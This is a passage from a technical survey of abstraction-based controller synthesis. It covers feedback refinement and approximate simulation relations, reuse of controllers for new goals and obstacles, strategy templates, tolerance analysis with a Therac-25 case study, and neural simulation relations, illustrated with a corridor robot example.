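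Neither example meets these conditions. "Dock" is not one of the robot's own inputs. If the abstraction used "left" and "right" instead, each would have to lead from "undocked" to both "docked" and "undocked". No controller is guaranteed to dock in this corrected abstraction, although a real robot that tries left and then right always docks within two steps. In the shuttle example, a move from A to the middle would have to lead to both copies of the middle. The copies would no longer show where the robot came from, so the abstract controller would need its own memory.

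The corridor table from the first section meets both conditions. R pairs each position in the corridor with its cell, and every position beyond the ends with one extra abstract state, "outside", for which the table lists no inputs. Meyer, Girard and Witrant (2017) also use one extra abstract state for everything outside the region of interest in *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models*.

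The input condition holds because the table allows −1, 0 and +1 in every cell and the robot can use all three at every position. The outcome condition holds because the table lists every cell that the reachable positions touch. It would fail if the engineer had listed only cell 9 for cell 7 under +1. The robot always lands in cell 9 when there is no disturbance, but from 3.0 metres with a disturbance of −0.2 it lands at 3.8 metres, in cell 8.

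Since each position belongs to one cell, the robot only has to look up its current cell in the abstract controller. The outcome condition is harder to satisfy when the position sensor is imprecise. Suppose readings can be wrong by up to e metres. A robot at 3.45 metres may get a reading in cell 7 or cell 8, so R must pair its position with both. If the reading is in a cell with left edge a, the true position is between a − e and a + 0.5 + e. After the input 0, the next reading is between a − 0.2 − 2e and a + 0.7 + 2e. This range stays within the three cells in the table as long as 0.2 + 2e is at most 0.5. The same calculation applies to the inputs +1 and −1, so the table remains valid for sensor errors of up to 15 centimetres.

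Reissig and colleagues show that treating the sensor error as one more disturbance of the robot's position can produce a false guarantee. In their example, input 1 leads to the goal from state b, input 0 leads to it from state c, and the sensor can confuse b with c. If the error were a disturbance, the robot would really jump between b and c, the controller would always receive the correct state, and the robot would reach the goal. In reality, the robot may be in c while the sensor keeps reporting b. The controller then applies input 1 forever, which leaves the robot in c.

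### One proof for every controller

The main theorem about feedback refinement relations covers any controller K, with or without memory, that works with the abstraction. A quantizer connects K to the robot by reporting an abstract state that R pairs with the robot's current state. If there are several such abstract states, it may report any of them. Let sₖ be the robot's state at step k, tₖ the reported state and uₖ the input that K picks.

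1. K picks an input uₖ that is available at tₖ. By the input condition, the robot can execute it in sₖ.
2. The robot moves to an outcome sₖ₊₁, and the quantizer reports some tₖ₊₁ that R pairs with it. By the outcome condition, tₖ₊₁ is an outcome of uₖ at tₖ in the abstraction.
3. Repeating these steps shows that the reports and inputs form a run of the abstraction under K.

The abstraction under K could therefore have produced any sequence of reports and inputs that the robot produces under K. The controller never has to query the abstraction, because the quantizer supplies the next abstract state. The input condition also handles the dead battery from the previous section by ensuring that the robot cannot get stuck in a state where the abstraction would continue.

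Reissig and colleagues also proved the converse. If every controller for the abstraction can be connected to the robot in this way, and the resulting reports and inputs always form a run of the abstraction under the same controller, then R must be a feedback refinement relation. The outcome condition must hold because, if it failed, some input u at some abstract state t could lead to a report t′ that the abstraction does not list as an outcome. A controller that allows every available input would allow u at t, and the robot could then produce a sequence that the abstraction cannot.

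This makes the relation exactly as strict as it must be for every controller to transfer. A particular controller may transfer without it. For example, in the faulty corridor table that omits cell 8, the error does not affect a controller that never uses +1 in cell 7. But an engineer who does not yet know the task cannot tell which errors are harmless, because that depends on which controller the task will require.

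Both theorems hold for every controller and do not depend on a specification. The engineer brings in the specification afterwards, translating it conservatively to the abstraction and searching for a controller there. If the search succeeds, the main theorem lets the engineer carry the controller over to the robot, and the conservative translation ensures that the robot's runs satisfy the original specification. Neither the corridor table nor its check involved the goal, so the engineer can use the same table and proof for a goal at either end.

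If the search finds a controller for the new goal, the theorems guarantee that it will work on the robot, but they do not guarantee that one exists. They cover a wide range of goals, including any requirement on sequences of states and inputs. Because both systems use the same inputs, a rule such as "never use +1 three times in a row" also transfers. This would not follow from an alternating simulation relation, where the concrete inputs can differ from the abstract ones.

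If one feedback refinement relation links the robot to a detailed model and another links that model to a coarser one, their composition links the robot directly to the coarser model, so an engineer can stack abstractions without a new proof. Reissig and colleagues also showed that, under a mild technical condition, any abstraction with a feedback refinement relation can be replaced by one whose states are sets of concrete states, so dividing the state space into cells loses no generality.

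### Looser relations and what they require

Feedback refinement restricts both inputs and outcomes, and an engineer can drop either restriction. *Memoryless concretization relation* drops the requirement that both systems use the same input. Strong alternating simulation, an earlier relation by Borri, Pola and Di Benedetto, keeps that requirement and relaxes the outcome condition. The table below shows what each choice requires of the concrete controller.

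| | Every abstract state paired with the outcome must be listed | One of them is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Same input in both systems | Feedback refinement: abstract state only, no added memory | Strong alternating simulation: abstract state only, but added memory |
| Concrete input may depend on the exact state | Memoryless concretization: exact state, no added memory | Alternating simulation: exact state and added memory |

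The controller needs the added memory only when some concrete state belongs to several abstract states, as the middle does in the shuttle example. Calbert and colleagues proved that if the cells do not overlap, every alternating simulation relation is also a memoryless concretization relation. The cells in the dock example do not overlap, so its controller needs to know which side the robot is on but does not need to remember anything.

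Their example of why a controller should use the exact state is a robot that has to reach 0 on a line from −L to L. It can move any distance, and there is no disturbance. The abstraction has three cells: negative positions, zero, and positive positions. Under feedback refinement, the robot must use the same input at every negative position. Any such input overshoots from some positions or falls short from others, so no controller for the abstraction is sure to reach 0. Memoryless concretization allows the abstract input "go to zero", which the interface function translates into u = −x, where x is the robot's exact position, and the robot arrives in one step.

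The advantage remains when the target is less extreme than exact zero and there are disturbances. Suppose the corridor robot could use any input between −1 and +1. In cell 7, the abstract input "go to cell 8" could stand for u = 3.75 − x, which aims at the middle of cell 8. The disturbance then leaves the robot between 3.55 and 3.95 metres, so cell 8 is the only successor. A constant input cannot achieve this, because the positions it can lead to span 0.9 metres and a cell is only 0.5 metres wide.

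The controller needs a more accurate sensor than the original table, which tolerates an error of 15 centimetres. It computes u from the reading, so an error of up to e shifts the robot's position by up to e and the next reading by up to 2e. The next reading is certain to be in cell 8 only if 0.2 + 2e is less than 0.25, so e must be below 2.5 centimetres.

An engineer with overlapping cells can also make any alternating simulation relation memoryless by adding transitions to the abstraction, but the extra transitions can rule out solutions. In an example from Calbert and colleagues, a robot has to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle, and one of its states belongs to two abstract states, b and c. The original abstraction has two solutions, one of which passes through b. A memoryless controller has no record that the robot should be treated as being in b, so it also allows the input meant for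 c, which leads to the obstacle. The added transitions include this possibility, so only the solution that avoids the ambiguous state remains.

The same trade-off appears in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*. In its main example, a system has to cross five cells, two of which overlap, in as few steps as possible. The best controller needs at most 3 steps with alternating simulation but up to 4 with memoryless concretization, because the abstraction must then allow for the slower of the two overlapping cells. In a two-dimensional example with overlapping circular cells, alternating simulation requires only enough successor cells to cover the reachable region, and 4 are enough, while memoryless concretization requires all 15 cells that touch the region.

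Calbert and colleagues also introduce two relations in which the controller determines the next cell before the robot moves. Under a predictive simulation relation, the controller uses the robot's exact state to choose an input and a cell that is sure to contain the resulting state. In the five-cell example the worst case is still 3 steps, but the controller can save a step when the robot is in a favourable part of a cell, provided it stores how the cell is subdivided.

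Under a feedforward abstraction relation, the next cell depends only on the current cell and the abstract input. The engineer can then plan the whole sequence of cells in advance, and the concrete controller only has to follow it. "Go to cell 8" is an input of this kind. Such relations typically require that some feedback make runs from different starting points converge. Suppose it multiplies the distance between two runs by at most ρ at each step, with ρ below 1. For a system without disturbances and with n state variables, whose cells are balls of radius ε centred on a grid, the construction works if the grid spacing η satisfies

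η ≤ 2ε(1 − ρ)/√n.

If ρ is 0.9, the grid must therefore be ten times finer in each direction than if ρ is 0.

Reissig and colleagues proved that feedback refinement carries controllers over regardless of the specification, and the same is true of all five relations in the classification. Calbert and colleagues treat the concrete system, its interface function, and any abstract state the interface has to store as a single system. They prove that this combined system always has a feedback refinement relation with the abstraction, so the theorem about every controller applies to it. Conversely, they prove for each relation that if an interface with the corresponding structure works for every abstract controller, then the relation must hold. This converse requires a technical assumption that matters only for the predictive and feedforward relations.

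The choice of relation therefore affects the hardware and computing effort a controller needs, and an engineer can make that choice before knowing the task. Controllers for alternating, predictive and feedforward relations generally have to store abstract states and consult the abstraction while the robot is running, whereas those for memoryless concretization and feedback refinement do not. In practice the problem is less common than the counterexamples might suggest because, according to the same classification, most published methods use either cells that do not overlap or a deterministic abstraction. In the first case, alternating simulation coincides with memoryless concretization, and in the second with the feedforward relation.

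An abstraction built efficiently for one task may not cover another, even if the relation behind it does not depend on the specification. *Abstraction Relations over Dynamical Systems* (Calbert, 2024) classifies the relations without reference to any specification, then develops algorithms that build the abstraction and its controller together for one particular problem. These algorithms save computation by exploring only the regions relevant to that problem, so the abstraction may have no transitions for places the original task never required the robot to visit. If a new goal lay in one of those places, the engineer would have to extend the abstraction and check the new transitions.

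## What survives when goals, obstacles or dynamics change

An engineer can use the corridor table for goals and obstacles that nobody had in mind at design time. The argument that the resulting controller will work on the real robot has three premises:

1. The feedback refinement relation holds for the robot as deployed, so the table still lists every move the robot can make.
2. The engineer can state the new task in terms of cells, rounding goals inward and obstacles outward.
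3. The table has a controller for the new task, and the robot starts in a cell from which that controller succeeds.

If all three are true, a robot that looks up its current cell in the new controller achieves the new task. This follows from the rounding and from the transfer theorem of Reissig and colleagues. The argument does not use the old goal or the old controller. A new goal or obstacle does not change the relation, but the new task may be hard to state in cells or impossible to achieve. New dynamics can invalidate the relation.

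### Two goals from one table

Suppose the first task is to reach cells 16–19, which run from 7.5 to 9.5 metres, and stay there. The computer checks that each of these cells has an input that keeps the robot within the four, and each does. For example, −1 in cell 19 leads to cell 16, 17 or 18. The computer then works backwards from the four cells. The same search on the same table solves the unseen task, which is to reach and stay in cells 2–5, from 0.5 to 2.5 metres.

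| Task | Cells with input +1 | Cells with input 0 | Cells with input −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and stay in cells 16–19 | 1–16 | 17, 18 | 19, 20 |
| Reach and stay in cells 2–5 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5–20 |

The table and the relation transfer to the new task, but neither controller works for the other task. A robot that starts in cell 3 with the old controller leaves the new goal, drives to the other end of the corridor and stays there, as the old proof guarantees.

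The table also bounds how long the new task takes. Under −1 the robot moves at least one cell to the left per step, so it gets from cell 19 to cell 5 within 14 steps. The real robot moves at least 0.8 metres per step, so it gets from just below 9.5 metres to just below 2.5 within 9 steps. The table's bound is correct but loose, which matters if the new task has a deadline. If the robot had to arrive within 10 steps, the search would find no controller, although the robot can always do it.

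### Stating the new task in cells

A small change to a goal can make it unsolvable with the existing table. Suppose the first goal shrinks by 10 centimetres at each end and now runs from 7.6 to 9.4 metres. Only cells 17 and 18 lie wholly inside it, and no input is guaranteed to keep the robot in them. Yet a robot that knows its exact position can stay in the smaller goal by using input 0 between 7.8 and 9.2 metres, +1 below 7.8 and −1 above 9.2. The engineer can recover this solution by splitting cell 16 at 7.6 metres and cell 19 at 9.4. This changes the model, so the engineer has to compute the transitions into and out of the new pieces and check the relation for them. The rest of the table stays the same.

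A run also records the robot's position only once per step, which can hide a collision. Suppose a wall stands between 4.5 and 5.0 metres. From 4.4 metres, the input +1 takes the robot to somewhere between 5.2 and 5.6 metres. No position in the run lies inside the wall, although the robot has driven through it. A table with half-metre cells still rules out the move, because it also lists cell 10, where the wall is, as an outcome of +1 in cell 9. A table with 10-centimetre cells would treat the move as safe. The engineer can prevent this by widening every obstacle to at least 1.2 metres, the longest distance the robot can cover in one step.

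Some tasks cannot be stated in terms of these cells. "Return to the dock before the battery runs low" depends on the battery's charge, which is not part of the state. The engineer would have to add the charge to the state, build a larger table and establish a new relation.

### Obstacles that stand still and obstacles that move

Suppose a pallet is left in cells 10–13, from 4.5 to 6.5 metres, while the robot is in cell 5 and its goal is cells 16–19. The old controller uses +1 in every cell on the way, so the robot hits the pallet within four steps. The old proof is still correct, because its specification did not include a pallet. The simulation relation also still holds, because the pallet does not affect how the robot moves before reaching it.

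The engineer marks the four cells as forbidden and runs the search again. Working backwards from the goal, the computer adds cells 14, 15 and 20 and then stops. It cannot add cell 9, because +1 there leads to cell 10, 11 or 12, so it reports that the robot cannot reach the goal from cells 1–9. This is also true of the real robot, which would have to cross 2 metres of pallet with steps of at most 1.2 metres. In other cases, a coarse table can produce such a report even when the real robot could reach the goal. In the same table, every cell from 1 to 9 still has an input that keeps the robot within those cells, so it can wait there until somebody moves the pallet.

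All this requires the pallet to be on the map before the robot chooses its next input. In this corridor, the pallet can be added even when the robot is already in cell 9, because the robot can still back away with −1. A heavier robot that needs several steps to stop would need the pallet on the map earlier.

A moving obstacle changes the problem more. Suppose a cart replaces the pallet, and at each step it can stay where it is or move one cell to either side. The controller does not set the cart's moves, so the search has to treat the cart as an opponent, as it does the disturbance. Each state of the model is now a pair of cells, one for the robot and one for the cart, which makes 400 states. The robot's transitions stay the same. The engineer adds the cart's transitions, and the relation holds for the pair only if that list is complete.

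No controller can guarantee that the robot avoids this cart and stays in the corridor. The cart can advance on the robot one cell at a time until the robot is trapped at one end, and the robot cannot be sure of getting past because a step may carry it only one cell. For any guarantee, the engineer has to assume something about the cart, for example that it never goes beyond cell 8. A robot that starts on the right can then reach cells 16–19 and stay there safely, but this is no longer guaranteed if the cart goes beyond cell 8.

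### A different floor

If the floor becomes less slippery and the disturbance w never exceeds 0.1, the robot can make fewer moves than before. The table still lists all of them, so the relation and every controller based on it remain valid. A slightly more slippery floor may also be harmless, because a coarse table often lists some moves that the robot could not make on the original floor.

On ice, w can be anywhere between −1 and +1. From cell 7, the input +1 can take the robot to any position from 3.0 to just below 5.5 metres, which touches cells 7 to 11. The table lists only cells 8, 9 and 10, so the relation no longer holds. Both goals lose their guarantees because both proofs relied on the table. The engineer can build a new table for the ice, but the search finds no controller for either goal. Sliding can vary the robot's position by 2 metres in a single step, and each goal is only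 2 metres wide.

An old controller can still be safe after the relation breaks. For example, the controller that goes right below 5 metres and left from 5 metres on keeps the robot in the corridor on ice, even though the original proof no longer applies. When the robot goes right from below 5 metres, it ends up between its old position and 7 metres. When it goes left from 5 metres or beyond, it ends up between 3 metres and its old position. Without the relation, the engineer has to check each controller separately.

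### Strategy templates

Searching again is quick for 20 cells, but real abstractions can have millions of states. One way to save work is to compute a large family of controllers for each goal, so that some of them also suit the next goal. For a safety requirement, a single controller can represent the whole family. Meyer and colleagues note that a model's safety controllers include a largest one, which allows every input that any of the others allows. Goals such as "reach this region and stay there" are harder, because a controller that allows unlimited waiting may never bring the system to the region.

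Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, represent such families with strategy templates. They describe synthesis as a game on a graph in which the controller chooses the next move in some states and the environment in others. A template marks the controller's moves in three ways:

- The controller must never take an unsafe move.
- It may take a co-live move only finitely many times.
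- If a run returns forever to states where a live group of moves begins, the controller must keep taking some move from the group.

Every controller that respects the marks achieves the goal. For the goal of staying in cells 16–19, the input 0 (wait) is co-live in cells 2–15 and the input −1 (turn back) is co-live in cells 4–15, so the robot may use them there any finite number of times. Closer to the left end, the same inputs are unsafe because they could take the robot out of the corridor. Computing a template has the same worst-case complexity as computing a single controller.

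To add a requirement, the engineer computes a template for it alone and combines its marks with those of the existing template. Suppose the robot must avoid a wet patch in cells 1 and 2. The new template marks a few inputs near the patch as unsafe, such as −1 in cell 4. From any cell outside the patch, the robot can still choose an input that both templates allow at every step, so the existing template for the goal remains usable.

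The pallet in cells 10–13 creates a conflict between the old and new templates. The new template forbids +1 in cells 7, 8 and 9, and the old one allows 0 and −1 there only finitely often, so the robot has no input it can keep using in these cells. The algorithm of Anand and colleagues adds a requirement that the robot eventually leave such cells for good, and solves the games again. After a few rounds, it has removed cells 1–9, which leaves cells 14–20, as in the search from scratch.

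Anand and colleagues tested their program, PeSTel, on more than 1,400 games derived from the benchmarks of a synthesis competition, with randomly generated goals added. When the goals arrived one at a time, PeSTel took 91 milliseconds on average, while GenZiel, an established solver that has to start again for each new goal, took 208. PeSTel was faster in 97% of the games, although it timed out on two and GenZiel on none. The advantage in mean time came from reuse, since with all goals given at once PeSTel averaged 60 milliseconds and GenZiel 47. PeSTel was slowest when the goals were incompatible, because it detected this only after solving most of them separately. That is a drawback for unseen tasks, where learning early that a task is impossible can be as useful as getting a controller.

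Templates can also miss solutions. Suppose a robot's task allows it either to settle at place a or to keep returning to place b forever. In an example of this form, the template records only the second option. If a later requirement limits the robot to finitely many visits to b, the algorithm reports that the robot cannot succeed from any state, although it could succeed from all of them by settling at a. This did not happen in any of the test games that PeSTel finished. A missed solution can leave the robot without a controller for a task it could have done, but the robot never receives a controller that fails.

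The same marks help when a motor fails and some inputs disappear. The engineer marks the lost inputs as unsafe and checks for conflicts. In a test on more than 200 games, most had no conflict even when 30% of the controller's moves, chosen at random, were faulty. Random faults may be easier to handle than real ones, which tend to remove the same input everywhere. A corridor robot that loses the input +1 cannot stay in the corridor, because the disturbance can push it a little further left at every step.

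### Goals that change while the robot is moving

*Context-triggered Abstraction-based Control Design* (Nayak, Egidio and colleagues, 2023) uses templates for a robot in two rooms joined by a sliding door. A user can send the robot to any of three targets and change the request at any moment. Targets 1 and 2 are in the left room and target 3 is in the right one. Entering target 1 or 3 opens the door, and entering target 2 closes it. If the user asks for target 3 while the robot is on the left and the door is closed, the robot must first visit target 1 to open the door. It must then avoid target 2 on the way to target 3, because entering it would close the door again.

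Their method turns each part of the template into a motion problem, with a region to reach and regions to avoid, without using a grid of cells. It then solves this problem with a control Lyapunov function, a function of the robot's state that some input can always make smaller until the robot reaches the target. When the user changes the request, the robot switches to another motion controller at once, without completing its old journey.

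*Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bahari Kordabad, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) keeps the templates but replaces the Lyapunov functions with model predictive control. At each step the controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first input of the plan, and plans again from the new state. Each plan must avoid the obstacles for every disturbance within the assumed bounds. Once the robot reaches the target, a second controller keeps it there. In simulations, this method worked from a substantially larger set of starting states than the Lyapunov-based one and could also follow moving targets. The method applies only to systems with linear dynamics.

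Both methods guarantee arrival only if the request eventually stops changing. A user who keeps switching between targets 2 and 3 can keep the robot travelling forever, and then the only remaining guarantee is that it will not hit a wall. The specification includes the targets, the door and its rules from the start, so the robot can handle requests in an unforeseen order, but a fourth target would require a new specification and a new game.

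*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends templates to games in which the controller and its opponent move at the same time. If the opponent picks its actions with fixed but unknown probabilities, the controller can estimate them during the run and adjust its own choices within the template. Combining templates for several goals can miss solutions here too. *Follow the STARs* (2025) uses templates as a shield, a program that checks each action a learned policy proposes and replaces it if necessary. The policy can optimize its own reward while the shield enforces the specification, including goals that the robot must reach again and again. The shield still needs a correct model of the game.

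### Controllers built before the plant is known

Unlike templates, which keep the model fixed and let the goals vary, universal safety controllers keep the safety specification fixed and let the model vary. In *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers*, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) compute them from the specification alone, without a model of the plant, their term for the system to be controlled together with its surroundings. Each possible output of the controller has a condition on the plant, called a prophecy, and the controller may choose that output only if the plant satisfies the prophecy.

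The prophecy for an output α in a state q of the specification is the set of all plants for which some controller starts with α and satisfies the specification from then on. Finkbeiner and colleagues proved that the universal controller is correct for every plant on which the specification is achievable. They also proved that it is most permissive, meaning that it includes every correct controller for each such plant.

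For "never collide", however, the prophecy for "move left" amounts to "after moving left, the robot can avoid collisions forever". Checking this on a new map means solving a safety game on that map, which is the original problem. Finkbeiner and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the controller always requires an analysis of the new plant. Their method reduces the work by analysing only the parts that matter. In theory, the total computation grows linearly with the size of the plant and doubly exponentially with the size of the specification.

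One test of the prophecy-based method placed a robot in a maze with a second robot that it could not control. The plant model included the walls and the second robot's possible moves. As the maze grew, the standard method soon became too slow, while the prophecy-based method continued to scale. It did best on a specification that concerned only the first three steps, because the prophecies then had to look only three steps ahead. On 68 competition benchmarks with small plants, the two methods took about the same time.

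*Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (2025), a follow-up by the same four researchers, replaces the exact prophecies with short formulas learned from example plants. Formulas learned from a single 2 × 2 grid also worked on larger grids, where the program found controllers more than ten times as fast as the other methods.

Learned prophecies can be wrong on a new plant. In one example, a controller assigns computing tasks to two processors and must never give a task to a busy one. In the training plant, each processor sends a "busy" signal while it is working, and the program learns to assign tasks to processors that do not send the signal. In another plant, the processors send the signal only once they are overloaded, so the learned rule produces a controller that violates the specification. The program catches this by checking every new controller against a model of the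 new plant. If the check fails, the program learns again with that plant included. The guarantee comes from this check, and learning only makes the first attempt more likely to pass.

### How much change a finished controller tolerates

Sometimes the environment changes without warning while a controller is in use, and nobody can compute a new one. It then matters how large a change the existing controller can tolerate. *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (Meira-Góes, Kang et al., 2021) defines a controller's tolerance in terms of changes to the environment's transitions and shows how to design controllers with this tolerance in mind. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik et al., 2023) shows how to compute every set of extra transitions under which a given controller still satisfies a safety property. The method only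 has to consider additions, because removing transitions from an environment cannot make a safe system unsafe.

It is enough to list the largest safe sets of extra transitions, because all their subsets are also safe. There may be several, because two transitions can be harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, one might take a robot into a room it never used to enter, and the other might lead from that room into an obstacle. For the requirement to stay in the corridor, the controller that moves right at positions below 5 metres and left from 5 metres on has only one largest set. This set contains every extra transition that ends in a corridor cell, so the controller still meets this requirement on the ice.

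The main case study is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. An X-ray beam is safe only if a component called the flattener is in place. Meira-Góes and colleagues modelled this machine, its predecessor the Therac-20, and a nurse who chooses a beam, presses "enter", waits for the machine to be ready and fires. Both machines are safe with this nurse, so ordinary verification does not distinguish them.

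The Therac-20 and Therac-25 differ when the nurse selects the electron beam and then changes to X-rays. The Therac-20 tolerates this because a hardware interlock blocks the beam until the flattener is in place. In the Therac-25, the nurse can fire before the flattener has finished rotating. A software fix that blocks the keyboard during the rotation made the Therac-25 model exactly as tolerant as the Therac-20.

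In a model of London's Oyster card system, the requirement was that passengers never tap in with one card and out with another. The system tolerated no deviation from the expected behaviour. A model of a pump for pain medicine tolerated a nurse changing the settings before treatment, but not somebody unplugging it during treatment. Each case study took less than five seconds to analyse, although the pump's controller has 105 states. Without a shortcut that skips redundant sets, every case study exceeded the five-minute limit. Even with the shortcut, the running time in the worst case grows exponentially with the product of the numbers of states in the environment and the controller.

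The extra transitions can only connect states that the environment model already contains. The method therefore applies when a nurse presses familiar keys in an unfamiliar order, but not when the hospital installs a new keyboard with an extra mode. It also covers only safety, so a controller that tolerates a change may still never finish its task.

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, search in simulation for small changes to a system that make a controller trained by reinforcement learning violate its specification. If they find none, the controller may still fail under a change they did not simulate.

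## Approximate relations and learning them from data

The exact relations in the earlier sections require the model to account for every move of the robot. This is difficult when the model is much simpler than the robot, for example when a point sliding across a map represents a car with steering and momentum. An approximate simulation relation lets the two differ by at most a fixed distance ε, and the engineer leaves a margin of that size on the map. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Antoine Girard and George Pappas with proposing such relations in 2006 and 2007.

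### Staying within ε

Each system has an output, the part of its state that the specification concerns, such as the robot's position. Let x be a state of the concrete system with output h(x), and x̂ a state of the model with output ĥ(x̂). For systems without disturbances, a set R of pairs (x, x̂) is an ε-approximate simulation relation if it meets three conditions:

1. R pairs every starting state of the model with some starting state of the concrete system.
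2. The outputs of paired states are at most ε apart.
3. For every pair (x, x̂) in R and every model input û, there is a concrete input u such that R also pairs the next states.

If there are disturbances, u must work for every outcome, as in an alternating simulation relation.

Condition 3 implies that there is a rule for choosing a suitable u, called the interface function. *Control refinement for DAE systems* (2017) describes it as a map from the model's input and the current states of both systems to an input for the concrete system. As with alternating simulation, the controller runs the model alongside the robot. Condition 3 keeps their states paired, so condition 2 keeps their outputs within ε of each other for the whole run.

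To make this possible, R may have to leave out some pairs whose outputs are close. For example, a robot may be in the right place but moving so fast in the wrong direction that no input can keep it near the model. Condition 1 also assumes that the engineer can start the robot in the state that matches the model. If the engineer can't choose the starting state, every possible starting state of the robot needs a matching model state.

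### A robot on a line

Suppose a robot's position follows x' = ax + u, where a is a number between 0 and 1. The model stores positions only to the nearest 0.1 metres, so

x̂' = ax̂ + û + r,

where the rounding error r is at most 0.05 metres in either direction. The simplest interface gives both systems the same input, u = û. Subtracting the two equations shows how the error e = x − x̂ develops:

e' = ae − r.

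If the error is at most ε now, it is at most aε + 0.05 after the next step. This is no more than ε if

ε ≥ 0.05/(1 − a).

The set of all pairs at most 0.05/(1 − a) apart is therefore an approximate simulation relation. For a = 0.5 the bound is 0.1 metres, and for a = 0.9 it is 0.5 metres. The rounding is the same in both cases, but the bound is larger for a = 0.9 because the robot's dynamics remove only a tenth of the old error at each step, rather than half.

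For a = 1, as in the corridor, old errors never shrink, so the total error has no bound. If the input is 0.04 at every step, the model rounds each new position back to 0 and never moves, while the robot travels a metre in 25 steps.

The interface can prevent this by feeding the error back:

u = û − k(x − x̂), with k between 0 and 1.

The error now follows e' = (1 − k)e − r, so ε = 0.05/k. The bound is 0.1 metres for k = 0.5 and 0.05 metres for k = 1. The correction never exceeds 0.05 metres, so the model's inputs have to stay 0.05 metres inside the robot's limits. The interface also needs the robot's exact position, and a sensor error of up to s metres increases ε by s. A disturbance of up to 0.2 metres, as in the corridor, raises ε to 0.25/k.

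In this example the distance |x − x̂| is a simulation function, which assigns each pair of states a number that limits how far apart their outputs can be. The interface can keep this number from rising above a chosen level. Engineers usually look for a simulation function and an interface together, because the pairs of states whose number is below that level then form the relation.

### The cost of ε on a new task

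Like the corridor table, the relation can be used with any new map. The engineer enlarges every obstacle and shrinks every goal by ε on each side, then designs a controller for the model on the altered map. If the model stays more than ε from an original obstacle, the robot cannot touch that obstacle. If the model is inside a smaller goal, the robot is inside the original one.

The table shows the effect for a robot that moves in a plane, with each coordinate following the equation above.

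| Feature of the new map | On the model's map if a = 0.5 (ε = 0.1 m) | On the model's map if a = 0.9 (ε = 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 1 m wide | 1.2 m wide | 2 m wide |
| Goal from 7.6 to 9.4 m | 7.7 to 9.3 m | 8.1 to 8.9 m |
| Doorway 0.9 m wide | 0.7 m wide | Closed |

Any gap of 2ε or less counts as closed, even if the real robot could drive through it. This is a form of conservatism, like the loss of solutions from large cells, but an engineer who knows ε can tell in advance which maps will be too tight.

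The relation covers only specifications about the outputs. If the output is the robot's position, a proof that the model obeys a speed limit does not carry over to the robot. Rules about inputs do not carry over either, which is also true of alternating simulation. The errors add up when an engineer stacks models. If the robot stays within ε₁ of a detailed model, which stays within ε₂ of a simpler one, the robot stays within ε₁ + ε₂ of the simpler model.

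### Models that can turn faster than the robot

Huang and colleagues show how a simple model can require a large ε. In their example, the robot's input is its acceleration, which is limited, while the model's input is its velocity, which can change instantly. Suppose both are in the same place and moving left at 1 metre per second when the controller switches the model's velocity to 1 metre per second to the right. If the robot can accelerate by at most 1 metre per second per second, it needs two seconds to match the model's velocity, and by then it is 2 metres behind.

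Huang and colleagues therefore make the model's current input part of the relation, which becomes a set of triples (x, x̂, û). For linear systems, their simulation function measures the size of

x − Px̂ − Sû,

where P and S are matrices. In the example, P and S can be chosen so that this expression compares the robot's position with the model's position and the robot's velocity with the velocity that the controller has requested. A sudden change of û then shows up as an error before the positions have moved apart.

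This relation exists whenever the ordinary one does, and Huang and colleagues give an example where it exists with ε = 0.5 but no ordinary relation with that ε does. The drawback is that their definition requires only that some model input û keep the triple in the relation, whereas the ordinary definition applies to every û. A controller designed for a new task must therefore respect limits on how its inputs change, and an engineer would have to build those limits into the search.

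### Two networks in place of equations

These constructions start from equations for both systems. In *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024) try to learn the relation from data instead. They call the model the source system and the concrete system the target. Both are black boxes, meaning that a computer can run them from any state with any input and record the result, but has no equations for them. Neither system has disturbances.

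The method also needs a Lipschitz constant for each system. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its argument by a distance d changes its value by at most Ld. If these constants are unknown, Nadali and colleagues suggest estimating them from samples. But an estimate can be too low, and then the guarantee may be false.

Two neural networks, V and K, represent the relation and the interface, respectively. V gives each pair of states a score between 0 and 1, and a pair belongs to the relation if its score is at least 0.5 and the two states' outputs are at most ε apart. K takes the two states and the source's input and returns an input for the target. Nadali and colleagues made V a classifier because training a classical simulation function was numerically unstable.

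The training data form a grid over the pairs whose outputs are within ε. With safety margins η and γ that the user chooses, the networks must meet these conditions on the grid:

- Start: for every starting state of the source, some starting state of the target gives a score of at least 0.5 + η.
- Outputs: if K's input leaves the next outputs less than ε − γ apart, the pair scores at least 0.5 + η. Otherwise it scores below 0.5 − η.
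- Persistence, which the paper numbers (13): if a pair scores at least 0.5 + η, the next pair must score at least η more than it.

The computer trains V and K in turn, 500 iterations at a time, until all the conditions hold.

Meeting the conditions on a grid proves nothing about the states in between, so Nadali and colleagues add validity conditions based on Lipschitz constants. If e is the grid spacing, every pair that matters lies within e/2 of a grid pair. The score can change by at most L_V·e/2 over that distance, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. One validity condition is

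L_V·e/2 ≤ η.

A grid pair that scores at least 0.5 + η then guarantees a score of at least 0.5 for all pairs around it. A similar condition ensures that the output distance grows by at most γ between grid points, so a bound of ε − γ on the grid implies a bound of ε everywhere. If all these conditions hold, the networks define an ε-approximate simulation relation and need no further verification.

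Training does not involve a specification, so an engineer could design a controller for an unseen task on the small source system and pass it through K to the target.

### The vehicle and the double pendulum

Nadali and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of systems, both in simulation and with one graphics card.

| | Vehicle | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Source system | Car with 3 state variables | Single pendulum, 2 state variables |
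| Target system | Car with 5 state variables | Double pendulum, 4 state variables |
| ε | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Margin η | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Grid spacing e | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| Samples | 50 million | 1.5 million |
| Training time | 20 minutes | 12 hours |

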